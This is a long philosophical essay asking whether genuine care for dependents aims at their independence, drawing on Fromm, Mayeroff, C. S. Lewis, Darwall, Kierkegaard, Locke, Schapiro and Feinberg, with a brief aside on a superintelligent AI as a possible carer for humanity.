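# Whether Genuine Care for Dependents Aims at Their Independence

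## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Writers on parenting, teaching, disability and foreign aid have often held that someone who really cares for a dependent tries to make the dependent need them less. Suppose one father ties his five-year-old's shoes every morning, which takes twenty seconds and gets the child out of the house on time. Another father spends two weeks letting his daughter practice tying her own. They are late for school twice, but she learns to do it herself. Many people would say that the second father gave his child something the first did not. If the first father is still tying his child's shoes when the child is eleven, they may start to wonder whether he is meeting the child's needs or his own.

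The claim is that genuine care for a dependent aims at the dependent's independence, and that this aim distinguishes it from possession or control. A dependent is someone who cannot currently meet their important needs, or run their own life, without another's help. The carer is the person, institution or machine the dependent relies on for that help. Care means wanting another's good for their own sake, and acting on it. This account of care leaves out independence because including it would make the claim true by definition.

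### Three versions of the claim

People who make the claim may mean any of three things. The aim version is that independence is part of what care aims at, so wanting a child's good includes wanting her to manage without you. The sign version is that promoting a dependent's independence is some evidence that the carer really cares. The necessity version is much stronger, since it is that no one who fails to promote a dependent's independence really cares.

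All three versions appear within two pages of the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's *The Art of Loving* (1956). Fromm gives the aim version when he calls care for the child's growth the "very essence" of motherly love and takes such care to include wanting the child to separate from the mother. He gives the sign version when he calls "the willingness to bear separation" the test of a loving mother. He gives the necessity version when he writes that a mother "must wish and support" the separation, and that a woman who cannot do so may be affectionate but is not a loving mother. He does not distinguish the three, though an argument for one need not support the others.

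The aim version is fairly modest. A father who ties his daughter's shoelaces today because the bus is coming can still want her to learn to do it herself. Her independence need not be his only aim, since her comfort and safety are also part of her good and sometimes conflict with independence.

In *On Caring* (1971), the philosopher Mayeroff included the aim of independence in his definition of care. He wrote that to care for another person is to help that person grow, and that people grow partly by becoming more self-determining and choosing values grounded in their own experience. He distinguished this from wishing someone well and from comforting or maintaining them. In one of his examples, brain damage has left someone unable to grow in any meaningful sense. Mayeroff says that he can comfort this person and take an interest in their welfare, but that he cannot care for them in his sense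 of the word. On the broader definition given above, a nurse who comforts this patient for the patient's own sake does care. The necessity version follows from Mayeroff's account only because he uses the word narrowly, as he acknowledged, so the account gives no independent reason to think that the nurse's attitude is missing something.

Fromm offers a better reason for the sign version. While an infant is helpless, a possessive or domineering mother can behave just as a loving one does. They begin to behave differently when the child starts to pull away. Mayeroff's overprotective father fits the same pattern, because he responds more to his own needs than to the child's need to grow. Fromm gives no figures for how often this happens, and he presents his mothers and fathers as ideal types.

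The sign's strength as evidence of care depends on how many uncaring people show it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten caring parents teach their children to tie their shoes, and that six in ten uncaring parents also do so because they are tired of the chore. Seeing a parent teach then multiplies the odds that the parent cares by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), while seeing a parent refuse to teach reduces those odds to a quarter of what they were (0.1 ÷ 0.4). On these numbers, holding a dependent back is stronger evidence against care than helping them along is evidence for it. Other numbers would change the size of these effects, but people could still promote independence for reasons other than care. For example, a government that cuts a disabled man's benefits in the name of his independence may mainly want to save money.

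The necessity version is the easiest to refute because one counterexample is enough. For many dependents, helplessness is permanent, though Fromm, writing about love between equals, calls it "a transitory condition" and the ability to stand on one's own feet the permanent one. The psychologist Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, counts a mother with a severely disabled child and a husband whose wife has Alzheimer's disease among the most vivid examples of love and care. A defender of the necessity version must either deny that the husband cares or replace independence as the goal with something his wife could still gain or at least lose more slowly.

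Slowing a loss of ability may well count as promoting independence. The Jewish Standard's *Everything you do for me you take from me*, written by someone who works with older adults, argues that helpers who are quick to do things for them diminish their abilities, and that caring for them sometimes means standing back. Nobody expects a woman of ninety to need less help next year, but her carer can still try not to take over the things she can do.

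Different arguments bear on different versions of the claim. Theories of love, parental authority and teaching bear on the aim version because they offer reasons why the help should end. The capability approach, which judges how people fare by their real opportunities to do and be things they have reason to value, bears on what the aim should be. Development aid tests the sign version, since donors and colonial trustees have promised to prepare others for self-rule while deciding for themselves when those people were ready. People who will never be independent are the hard case for the necessity version.

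### Self-direction, independence and non-domination

In everyday speech, "independence" covers at least three conditions, and a person can have any one without the other two. "Autonomy" is the general word for all three.

Self-direction means acting on aims and values one endorses, whether or not one needs help to do so. Philosophers ordinarily use "autonomy" in a similar sense. Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* (2024) describes it as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that these must not be the product of manipulative or distorting outside forces. This condition matters for dependents because a carer can shape what they want, leaving them free to follow wishes that are really the carer's.

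Independence, in the strict sense, means being able to manage without the carer's help. Many feminist philosophers distinguish it from self-direction in their accounts of "relational autonomy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling autonomy "relational" may simply be a way of denying that it requires self-sufficiency.

Non-domination means not being subject to a power that another could use against you at will. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) traces the complaint against domination to the ancient Roman republic. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) sets out Pettit's 1997 definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to take account of the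 interests and opinions of the people affected. On this view the capacity is enough, so a kind master who never interferes still dominates his slave.

A disabled adult who directs her own assistants has self-direction without independence. In Disabled in Action's *A conversation with Judy Heumann on Independent Living*, Heumann, an American activist who could not walk, defines independent living as directing other people to do what she would do herself if she had no disability. A woman who lives this way might need an assistant to get out of bed, dress and cook, but she decides when she gets up, what she wears and what is for dinner.

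Whether she also has non-domination depends on who controls the help. If an official who dislikes her friends can withdraw her assistants, she has only self-direction, and only as long as the official chooses not to interfere. In *Independence Checklist*, the disability writer Pulrang (2014) asks readers whether they would risk losing services they need by doing several things that people disapproved of. He also asks whether they could eat cookies for dinner or go to a shop at three in the morning on a whim. None of these questions depends on how much help a person needs.

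In *General comment No. 5* (2017), the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities describes an arrangement in which a disabled person controls the money for her assistance and either recruits, trains and supervises the assistants herself or chooses among providers. The Committee calls this "independent living" and warns against reading the phrase solely as the ability to do daily tasks by oneself. In stricter terms, the arrangement gives her self-direction and a good deal of non-domination, but not independence. Heumann said that to many people, particularly in Latin communities, the word suggests doing things alone, and that she and her colleagues might have picked another had they thought of this at the start.

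A serf who can farm, build and cook, and who would manage well without his lord, has independence. He lacks non-domination, because his lord can punish or move him at will. If he spends his days on work he would quit at the first chance, he also has little self-direction.

Non-domination on its own is harder to picture. The nearest case may be a woman with advanced dementia whose carers must answer to a court, to inspectors and to a niece who visits without warning. She cannot manage alone or hold on to a plan, but nobody can use power over her as they please. O'Shea argues in *Disability and domination* that the ideal of non-domination does apply to people with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities, though he also examines the limits of contestation as a safeguard. Pettit usually relies on people being able to contest decisions made about them. This woman cannot, so someone has to do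 it for her, and that person then has power over her too.

A girl who learns to tie her shoelaces gains independence in one small matter. Letting her choose her shoes would add to her self-direction, even if her father still tied them. Neither would affect her father's power to send her back upstairs to change. A carer can therefore promote one kind of autonomy without changing the others. Gopnik's account of care suggests that the right kind varies with the dependent. On her account, a parent's task is to turn a child who cannot make decisions into someone who can, while a person caring for someone sick or old has to respect the autonomy they already have.

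Not everyone will agree that any of this belongs at the centre of care. According to the current edition of the encyclopedia's entry on autonomy, the high moral value that Western thought placed on self-government is very much a modern development. That does not make the value mistaken, but a defender of the claim has to argue for it and cannot assume that carers everywhere have aimed at self-government.

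### Parity and thresholds

A further question is how close the dependent should come to the carer's level. Gopnik treats a gap between them as almost part of the definition of care, since the carer has capacities or resources that the other person lacks. One possible goal is parity, where the dependent becomes the carer's equal. People can be equal in ability, power or status, and they can easily be equal in one of these but not another, just as they can be autonomous in one sense but not another.

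Parity of ability means that the dependent can do what the carer can do. The girl on the stairs will probably catch up with her father at tying shoelaces by seven and at most other things by her twenties. Parity of power means that each can impose on the other to the same extent. A disabled employer and the assistant who lifts her may come close to it despite a wide gap in physical ability, because she can dismiss him and he can resign. Parity of status means that both count equally, in morality or as members of a political community. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities starts from the principle that all human beings are born equal in dignity and rights, and it extends the right to live independently to every disabled person, regardless of intellectual capacity or need for support. A newborn already has equal moral status, though she has almost no power and will not be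 able to vote for many years.

On Pettit's view, as Sparrow explains it, equal status requires some real check on what the stronger party may do, but not equal means. Some citizens of Pettit's republic are rich and others poor, yet they can look each other in the eye because none of them dominates another.

The other possible goal is a threshold, a level of ability or freedom that is enough even if the carer has far more. A patient with a mended knee needs to be able to walk, not to become a surgeon. A teacher who aims at parity continues until the pupil is her equal, while one who aims at a threshold can stop once the pupil reads well enough to understand a contract. Independence, as defined here, is a threshold, because managing without help does not require matching the helper.

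Thresholds of freedom are harder to set than thresholds of ability. Whether a person can walk well enough doesn't depend on what others can do, but whether she is safe from another's power depends partly on how much power the other has. For example, a lock can protect her from a neighbour but not from an army. In *Civic Republican Disability Justice*, O'Shea (2018) considers whether justice for disabled people means maximizing non-domination or securing enough of it. He arrives at a broader framework that requires both the absence of oppressive relationships and the presence of certain capabilities.

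### Why the question now concerns machines

Some AI researchers expect a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in practically every field of thought. If one came to look after people, humanity would be the dependent. Darrach (1970), in the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky's view that people might permanently lose control to computers and then live only as long as the machines allowed. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," Minsky said. He also expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, a prediction that proved far too early. People seldom aim to make their pets independent, and Sparrow argues that even a kind machine's pets would be unfree. Other researchers hope for something more like a parent, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,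 has proposed giving machines maternal instincts. But most children eventually match their parents' abilities, while few people expect unaided humans to match a superintelligence.

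## Why caring for someone should mean wanting them to need you less

Take a mother who gives her eleven-year-old son his insulin. He has type 1 diabetes and would be dangerously ill within days without it, and so far she has given him every injection. The argument that she should want him to need her less has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who cares for a dependent wants what is good for the dependent, for the dependent's own sake, and acts on it.
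2. Running one's own life is part of a person's good, or a means to it.
3. This dependent could learn to run more of his own life if the carer helped.
4. So the carer has a reason to help him learn.

This conclusion is weaker than people who make the claim usually want, because it gives the mother a reason that other reasons can outweigh. A wrong dose of insulin can kill, so she may sensibly wait a year. The conclusion is also about the boy directing his own life, which is different from needing her less. In his case the two go together, because he can't easily sleep at a friend's house until he can inject himself. But Judy Heumann ran her own life while relying on assistants. "He should need me less" follows from "he should run his own life" only if the carer's help gets in the way of his running it or may one day stop. Both are usually true of parents and children.

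### Wanting another's good for their own sake

In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) distinguishes wanting someone's good from wanting it for that person's sake. John Stuart Mill thought people come to want money for itself because they have long associated it with the things it buys. Darwall points out that someone could come to want a neighbour's welfare in the same way. If the neighbour then suffered, this person would feel frustrated, as with any unfulfilled wish, whereas someone who cared would be sad on the neighbour's behalf.

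Darwall then defines what is good for someone as whatever one ought to want for him insofar as one cares for him. He treats care as sympathetic concern, a natural psychological state that we can recognize without a definition, so he avoids the circularity of defining care as wanting someone's good. The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that his definition amounts to an analysis of welfare, though she thinks the insight behind it is right.

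On Darwall's account, it is almost true by definition that a carer ought to want whatever is good for the dependent. But people don't always want what they ought to. A mother who sincerely believes that no boy can handle a needle before sixteen is mistaken about her son's good, yet it would be odd to conclude that she doesn't love him. So even for dependents who could learn, the argument does not establish the necessity version of the claim, that nobody who fails to promote independence really cares.

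Darwall also holds that a person's good can differ from what the person wants. A depressed man may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him but ask why that matters, since he doesn't think he is worth caring for. By the same reasoning, when a boy begs his mother to keep doing his injections, his wish doesn't settle what is good for him. This gives the carer some room to insist on independence or, equally, to withhold it.

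Carers rarely have only one motive. In *Necessary Care, Moral Practices, and the Cultivation of Competent Carers*, Carter (2025) reports Virginia Held's view that care requires valuing its recipients for their own sake, and Eva Kittay's view that a responsible carer identifies her own good and self-respect with the dependent's interests. That identification probably gets a mother out of bed at three in the morning to check her son's blood sugar, but it also means she has something to lose when he no longer needs her to.

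In *The Four Loves* (1960), C. S. Lewis describes Mrs Fidget, who cannot face being needed less. She often says that she lives for her family. She does all the washing, badly, though they could afford a laundry and beg her to use one. She cooks hot dinners in midsummer over their protests and waits up until two or three in the morning for anyone who is out late. They end up helping her do things for them that they never wanted done. Her husband begins to laugh again within a few months of her death.

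Lewis argues that a mother's affection includes a need to give, and therefore a need to be needed. Left to itself, he writes, this love wants the good of the person loved, but "only the good it can itself give". So Mrs Fidget wants her family's good, on condition that it comes from her. One could test whether the boy's mother sets the same condition by watching how she reacts when the school nurse offers to teach him. Mrs Fidget is a character sketch, not evidence of how common such people are, though later experiments have found people giving help in ways that protect their own status.

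### Comfortable dependence

Not everyone accepts that running one's own life is part of a person's good. *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (Darwall, 2006) explains that for hedonists who follow Jeremy Bentham, only pleasant feeling makes a life go well. On this view, choosing for yourself has value only if you are the best judge of what will please you or if you enjoy choosing. Suppose a thoroughly cheerful man of thirty lives with a wealthy aunt who pays his bills, picks his clothes and books his dentist. If she does all this better than he would, the hedonist has no objection.

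Richard Kraut would disagree, because he argues in *What Is Good and Why* (2007) that a person flourishes by developing natural powers, including those of thought, feeling and sociability, and enjoying their exercise. On this view, if the nephew has let his ability to plan and judge go to waste, he is missing something, however cheerful he is. Kraut's view helps the argument because nobody can exercise another person's powers for him. The aunt can buy a better coat than her nephew would have picked, but he gets no practice at picking coats. She therefore has a reason to step back even if she never makes a mistake.

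Still, Kraut's view supports growth more directly than it supports independence. The nephew could learn Greek, play the cello and argue with his friends while his aunt went on paying the bills. The argument covers him only if we add that planning and deciding are among the powers that matter most, perhaps because people use them to direct all the others. That seems plausible to me, but a hedonist can deny it without contradicting himself, as is true of most claims about the good life.

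Facts alone may not settle the matter. Darwall imagines a novelist who happily believes his book has sold 10,000 copies when it has sold 12. Two people could agree on every other fact and still disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall thinks the best life consists of activities that put a person in touch with things of real worth, and says he would wish this for his own children. Many parents would probably say something similar about the nephew. The hedonist can reply that these parents are only worried about what will happen to him later.

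That worry is a serious argument in its own right. If the aunt is sixty-five, she will probably die decades before her nephew, and she could go bankrupt next year, so even a hedonist should want him to learn to pay a bill. Kraut and the hedonist will therefore often give the same advice when the carer is human. Their advice differs when the help is so reliable that the dependent will never have to do without it, or when learning would deprive him of more pleasure than it could ever save.

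In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Heidegger distinguishes two ways of helping that fit the aunt's situation. She can leap in for her nephew, taking over what he has to deal with and handing it back finished. Heidegger warns that the person helped this way can become dependent and dominated, even if he doesn't notice. Or she can leap ahead of him, helping him see what he has to deal with and become free to deal with it. By "care", Heidegger means a structure of all human existence, roughly that each person's own life is at stake for that person, which has little to do with kindness. So if the aunt leaps in, she takes over her nephew's care in the sense that he no longer has his own life to see to.

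Heidegger presents leaping in and leaping ahead as two extremes with many mixtures in between, not as a test of love. An accountant who fills in a client's tax return leaps in, and most clients are grateful. The two extremes differ in who remains in charge of the matter, so a person can receive a lot of help without anyone leaping in. The contrast is therefore a better guide to self-direction than to independence.

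### Whether this dependent can learn

Whether a particular dependent can learn to do more is a question of fact, and a carer who wants to be needed has a motive to underestimate them. Everyone supposed that Mrs Fidget's daughter was "delicate", though Lewis never found out what the trouble was. After the doctor had briefly examined the girl, Mrs Fidget would take him into another room so that her daughter would have no worries about her own health. After her mother died, the daughter took riding lessons, danced all night and played a lot of tennis. Mrs Fidget could have accepted every other step of the argument with a clear conscience. Her case suggests that someone besides the carer should judge what the dependent can do, starting with the dependent.

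Mayeroff thinks a carer also has to trust the dependent to make mistakes and learn from them. The younger the child, the more a parent has to decide for him, sometimes just to keep him alive. But in Mayeroff's account, a caring parent makes these decisions believing they will strengthen the child's own ability to decide, and explains them where possible. The boy's mother might let him count the carbohydrates in his lunch when he is nine and, when he is eleven, draw up the dose while she checks it.

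Mayeroff's next condition is harder to accept. He says that the other person must actually grow as a result of what the carer does, and that if there is basically no growth, the carer is not caring. Suppose the mother teaches patiently for a year and her son still faints at the sight of the needle. On Mayeroff's view, she has not cared for him. He reasons that a carer whose help produces no growth can't be responding to the other's needs, but people can respond to a need and fail to meet it. Steyl (2019), in *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care*, defines caring action by its aim of meeting needs connected with the recipient's flourishing, and argues that this deals with consequences better than requiring success does. Steyl's definition fits the mother's case better. Mayeroff is right, though, that someone who never checks whether the help is working isn't paying much attention to the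 person helped.

Mayeroff is equally strict about motives. He says that if a parent is more interested in keeping the child dependent than in the child's becoming independent, "he does not care", however much he provides. On this view, overprotection isn't caring at all. In *Degrees of Care*, Bennett (2023) argues that care comes in degrees, which would let us say that Mrs Fidget cared for her family but did it badly. Lewis's own description is closer to Bennett's view, since he calls her case a perversion of affection, which implies that she had some affection to begin with.

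When a dependent really can't gain the ability, as with many people who will need care all their lives, the argument gives the carer no reason to pursue it.

### Working towards abdication

Mrs Fidget broke Lewis's rule that a love that gives must "work towards its own abdication". We feed children so that they will soon be able to feed themselves, and the giver's reward comes when she can say that they no longer need her. Lewis knew that people can work towards that moment and then hate it when it comes. His Dr Quartz is a devoted university teacher whose former pupils visit him in the evenings for long discussions. Sooner or later they disagree with him and defend their own view, perhaps successfully. The next time they visit, they are told that he is engaged, and he never sees them again.

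Mayeroff thinks the rule that carers should want to be needed less covers only some kinds of care. A therapist may hope the patient will stop coming. A parent helps a child learn to look after himself without meaning to end the relationship, and friends who help each other grow usually hope to stay friends indefinitely. You can want someone to need you less and still want to see them just as often. A son who does his own injections can still ring his mother every Sunday.

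In *Love Does Not Seek Its Own*, from *Works of Love* (1847), Kierkegaard wrote that the highest thing one human being can do for another is to make him free and help him stand by himself, which he summed up as "to stand alone—by another's help". His model is Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife because he helped others give birth to their own ideas. Kierkegaard concludes that the helper must hide his help. A plausible reason is that a man who knows he stands thanks to a benefactor isn't standing quite alone, since he is in the benefactor's debt and could be reminded of it. Mrs Fidget, by contrast, makes her help visible by waiting at the door with a tired face at two in the morning.

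However, the recipient of hidden help never agreed to it and cannot refuse it, and someone who secretly arranges another person's life has a good deal of power over that person. The better the helper hides, the harder it is for the recipient to tell care from good luck.

Neither Lewis nor Kierkegaard thought people would be best off needing nobody. According to Stern and Watts in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, Kierkegaard wanted to free people from burdens of dependency and attachment that only God could bear. Lewis says that a person's love for God must be largely a love born of need, and that a creature would be silly to boast to its Creator, "I'm no beggar." Both Christian writers therefore exempt God, who is infinitely superior and whose help never fails, from the rule that carers should want to be needed less. Lewis applies the rule to mothers, patrons and teachers, whose dependents can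 generally learn to do what they do.

### Respect as an alternative explanation

Darwall's work supports the idea that caring for someone means wanting their good, but he also gives a reason to doubt that letting people run their own lives is mainly a matter of care. When a small child protests against eating broccoli, her parents can treat the protest simply as evidence about her welfare, for instance that eating it will be unpleasant. But if she comes home to stay in middle age and her parents urge her to eat her broccoli over her protests, they do something objectionable.

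Darwall agrees that making her own decisions matters more to her well-being than it did when she was three, but he doesn't think this is the main reason her parents shouldn't nag her to eat green vegetables. If they took it into account and still concluded that nagging would make her better off, he thinks they would almost certainly be mistaken. But even if they were right, they would wrong her by treating a decision that was hers as a question about her welfare. He writes that the fault is "primarily a failure of respect", not misdirected care.

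This rests on a distinction between autonomy as a benefit, which others can promote, and autonomy as a claim, which others must honour. Darwall separates the two with another case, in which the shock of seeing you interfere with one person's choice would stop someone else from interfering with a third person's choice in exactly the same way. If autonomy is only a benefit to be promoted, you have no reason to hold back, because one interference will happen whatever you do. But if the first person has a claim against you, you have a reason to leave that person alone regardless.

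If Darwall is right, the daughter's parents could love her as much as any parents love a child and still fail to respect her. Someone who concluded from their nagging that they didn't really care would be wrong. This weakens the claim that promoting independence distinguishes care from control, since controlling people may lack respect rather than care.

But the objection has less force against teaching someone than against interfering with someone who can already choose. Fox (2019) argues in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism* that paternalism intrudes on areas that independent agents typically control. The boy with diabetes does not control his insulin yet, and he won't until somebody teaches him. His mother's concern for his good explains why she should teach him, which the respect we owe to competent adults does not. Darwall allows for this, since he counts autonomy as part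 of a mature person's welfare. He adds that treating children as if they already had the standing to make claims can help them acquire it. On this reading, the mother teaches her son because she cares about him, and once he can manage his insulin, she owes it to him to stop hovering, even if hovering would do him some good.

Some philosophers prefer not to separate care from respect. In an interview with Ethics of Care, *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, Kittay says that help isn't care until the person helped takes it up as care. Parents tell themselves that their children will thank them later, and if the children never do, she says, maybe it wasn't care. Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, objects that this standard doesn't reliably distinguish good care from bad and gives little protection against paternalistic abuse. For example, a carer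 who shapes what a dependent wants can also teach him to be grateful. Engster prefers an objective standard based on Darwall's theory, with attentiveness, responsiveness and respect added. That he has to add respect suggests that Darwall was right to treat it as separate from care.

*A Kantian Ethic of Care?* (2005) proposes a duty to care for people in need by strengthening and protecting their agency. Under such a duty, it is hard to care for someone without promoting their self-direction. But the duty doesn't require carers to feel anything for the people they look after, so we learn more from it about what we owe to dependents than about what someone who loves them will want.

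### The interfering lover

The philosopher David Velleman goes further and separates love from care altogether. In a passage that Stern and Watts quote, he writes that a lover who was just a bundle of urges to care, share, please and impress would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". Following Kant, he holds that love is an appreciation of the beloved's value and does not aim at any result. If he is right, love aims at neither the beloved's independence nor her comfort. A parent who is always trying to teach a child resilience can be as much of a nuisance as Mrs Fidget.

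Stern and Watts reply that human beings are needy as well as valuable. Someone who attends lovingly to another person will notice her needs, and noticing them calls for a response. They draw partly on the Danish thinker K. E. Løgstrup, who held that we never deal with another human being without holding something of that person's life in our hands. Løgstrup thought people agree about many basic needs, so someone who finds a stranger having a heart attack should not agonize over whether help is in the stranger's interests. But he also thought we have only the other person's well-being in our hands, not their will. He forbids us to rob people of their independence "even for their own sake". If two people disagree about what would be good for one of them, they should talk it over, and each should allow that they might be wrong.

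This answers the charge that caring for people must mean encroaching on them. It gives less support to the idea that carers should promote independence, because Løgstrup treats independence as a limit on what a carer may do. A mother could stay within that limit and never teach her son to inject himself. Kierkegaard's helper, by contrast, aims to make the other person able to stand alone. Darwall might add that Løgstrup's limit simply amounts to respect, though Løgstrup derives it from the same demand to care.

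### How much independence tells us about care

People can promote independence without caring. Suppose a father wants his seventeen-year-old son out of the house so that he can rent the room. He teaches the boy to cook, open a bank account and read a lease, just as a loving father might. But unlike a loving father, he is likely to stop helping once he finds a tenant, whether or not his son can cope. He may not help even if his son loses his job soon after moving out.

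The owner of a garage may pay for a mechanic's training so that she can run the workshop without him. She then needs less supervision and he makes more money. He has made her more independent, but only in ways that suit him, and if she talks about opening her own garage, he may check her contract for a way to stop her. Dr Quartz resembles the owner in one respect, since nobody could have told from his teaching how he would react to a pupil who no longer deferred to him.

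We therefore learn more from what people do when they stand to lose something by a dependent's independence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seven in ten caring parents keep helping a child towards independence even if they will lose the child's company or admiration, and that only one in ten uncaring parents do. Seeing a parent keep helping would multiply the odds that the parent cares by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1), compared with 1.5 in the earlier shoelace example. Seeing a parent stop would cut the odds to a third of what they were (0.3 ÷ 0.9). On these numbers, stopping is far from proof of indifference, which seems right, since Lewis thought that every honest person will admit to having felt Mrs Fidget's temptation.

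People can also care without promoting independence. A nurse may look after a dying man who will need her more each day. She can't make him need her less, and nobody should hold that against her. While he is awake, she can ask whether he wants the window open and whether he would like his morphine before or after his brother's visit, so he still makes some decisions himself. Once he is unconscious, he can't make even those decisions, but she may still turn his pillow for his sake.

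Even people who could learn to manage alone sometimes stay dependent on someone who cares about them. In some marriages, one person does all the driving and the other does all the cooking for forty years. Neither could manage well alone, and neither tries to teach the other, but few people would say they don't care about each other. With each other's help, both live much as they want to. But if the wife who cooks learns she has a year to live, she may well spend some of it teaching her husband to cook.

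## Parental authority and why it ends

If the boy with diabetes refuses an injection because he wants to get back to his game, his mother can switch the game off and insist. If her husband had diabetes and refused his insulin, she could plead with him or ring his doctor, but she would have no right to hold him down. Parents have authority over their children, meaning they may decide for them and expect obedience. Care alone can't explain this authority, because she wants what is good for her husband too. The traditional explanation is that children lack something adults have, which implies that the authority should end once they have it.

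### Locke on the power of parents

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the best-known version of this explanation. Locke was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, who derived the absolute power of kings from the authority of fathers, starting with Adam. Locke therefore had to show that parents rule small children and that their rule is not a model for the rule of kings.

Locke holds that a free person orders his actions and possessions as he likes within the law, without being subject to anyone else's arbitrary will. People know the law of nature only through reason, so a newborn can't follow it and isn't yet free. Parents' power over a child comes from their duty to preserve, feed and educate him. Until he understands enough to direct his own will, "he that understands for him, must will for him too". He becomes free when he reaches the condition that made his father free.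 Locke compares parental rule to swaddling clothes, which support a weak infant and loosen as he grows until they drop off.

On Locke's account, parental power belongs to whoever cares for the child. A father who stops looking after his children loses his power over them, and a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child has as much as any natural father. Parents also can't stop too early. The father who wanted to rent out his son's room would have to wait until the boy could cope, because Locke says that giving a child unlimited liberty before he can reason is to "thrust him out amongst brutes".

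In Locke's account, a son becomes as free as his father once he can understand the law, even if he is still much less wise. English law presumed that a man could do so at twenty-one. Locke accepts that age, virtue and merit put some people above others, but says this is compatible with everyone's equal right to natural freedom.

Someone still has to judge when a child has reached the threshold. Locke quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who thought that common sense could judge this more easily than learning could. A fixed age is cruder than either, since some people could manage their affairs at sixteen and others can't at thirty. But it takes the decision away from parents who would rather not let go. Mrs Fidget's daughter, for example, would have come of age at the fixed age no matter how delicate her mother thought she was.

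Parents can keep power over their children after their authority ends at the children's coming of age. Fathers can usually leave their property to whichever children please them most, and Locke admits that this keeps grown sons obedient. He says it has nothing to do with fatherhood, since a Frenchman would have the same hold over an Englishman who hoped to inherit from him. That is true, but a man of forty who gives up the woman he wants to marry for fear of losing the farm is still dominated by his father, even though the two are equal in status.

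Locke also describes how a parent's rule might never end. He supposes that in the first ages of the world, grown children kept bringing their quarrels to their father. He was fond of them all and they trusted him, so no one asked whether they had turned twenty-one. They let him become their king by "a tacit, and scarce avoidable consent". Locke argues that such kings ruled by consent and had no natural right to rule. The story also suggests that people are less likely to notice that parents' authority has ended when the parents govern well.

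Locke sees little danger that parents will be too harsh while their authority lasts, because he thinks God has made them tender towards their children. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, by contrast, treats power over children as a problem even when the people who hold it are loving.

### What exactly a child lacks

Locke says that children lack reason. Tamar Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), argues that philosophers have confused two things this could mean. In one of her examples, a father asks his two-year-old which pajamas she would like to wear. He respects her choice up to a point, but on a cold night he will overrule her if she insists on a thin pair. If he tried to force his wife into warmer pajamas, she would object that he was treating her like a child.

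According to what Schapiro calls the proficiency argument, the father may overrule his daughter because children make bad choices, but many adults make bad choices too. Howard Cohen, who argued for equal rights for children in 1980, thinks that people who choose badly are entitled to help, but that others may not force it on them. Adults who can't understand a contract hire a lawyer, and Cohen would let children have advisers too. Schapiro wants an argument that could convince someone like Cohen.

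Schapiro therefore prefers the attributability argument, that a young child can't yet make choices of her own, good or bad. If a severely depressed friend set out to quit a job she normally enjoys, you might feel entitled to stop her, even by a trick, because the decision seems to come from the illness and she isn't herself. A child, Schapiro suggests, is not yet herself. Following Kant, she thinks adults can step back from their impulses and act on principles they accept, while a small child is still largely at the mercy of what she wants or fears. The girl hasn't yet formed a will with authority over her own life, so her father doesn't usurp that authority when he makes her change.

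The child's inability to govern herself doesn't yet explain why adults should govern her. Schapiro replies that adults' rule is as alien to the child as the rule of instinct, and that they have to make it better. They must look after her interests, which include an interest in learning to govern herself, so rule that is "benevolent but tyrannical or infantilizing" falls short. As far as possible, they should also present their decisions as applications of a principle that the child could one day adopt. For example, they can say "It's freezing, and we dress for the weather" instead of "Because I said so," even if she is too young to follow the reasoning.

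This gives parents a stronger reason to promote self-direction than care does. If Schapiro is right, the mother of the boy with diabetes has no right to give him orders unless she helps him learn to govern himself. But we can't tell whether she loves him from whether she helps.

Older children are harder to fit into Schapiro's account. When parents decide whether a sixteen-year-old may drive, they ask how likely she is to crash, not whether the crash would be her own act. Schapiro answers that such questions about skill arise only because we have already accepted that adults may decide. She now revises her 1999 suggestion that children gain authority over one area of life at a time, but that earlier view seems to suit teenagers better. A fifteen-year-old who has refused meat for three years and can explain why has made that choice her own in any ordinary sense, even if she is hopeless with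 money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* reports another suggestion, by Franklin-Hall, that adolescents may be autonomous and yet at a stage of life that justifies paternalism. If so, parents' authority continues after their children gain the autonomy whose absence was supposed to explain it.

The two arguments for parental authority differ most when one adult is much wiser than another. If parents have authority because children choose badly, then the wiser adult has some claim to run the other's life, and the claim gets stronger as the gap in wisdom widens. If parents have authority because a child's choices aren't yet her own, no amount of wisdom gives one adult a parent's authority over another.

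### Keeping a child's future open

Parents can also take a choice away from a child long before she is old enough to make it. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have "rights-in-trust" that protect them from this. Joseph Millum quotes his main illustration in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014). A two-month-old baby can't walk down the pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would violate, in advance, her right to do so. Feinberg thought that every freedom adults have, such as the freedom to choose a religion, has a counterpart that others must save for the child. Together these make up her right to an open future. He compared the person who guards these rights to a trustee. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a commentary on his essay, the trustee protects them partly against the child herself, who might happily give up school at nine.

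Feinberg was responding to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school earlier than other parents could. An Amish boy who leaves early may be well prepared to farm but poorly prepared to become a doctor. Feinberg wrote that education should send a child into the adult world with "as many open opportunities as possible".

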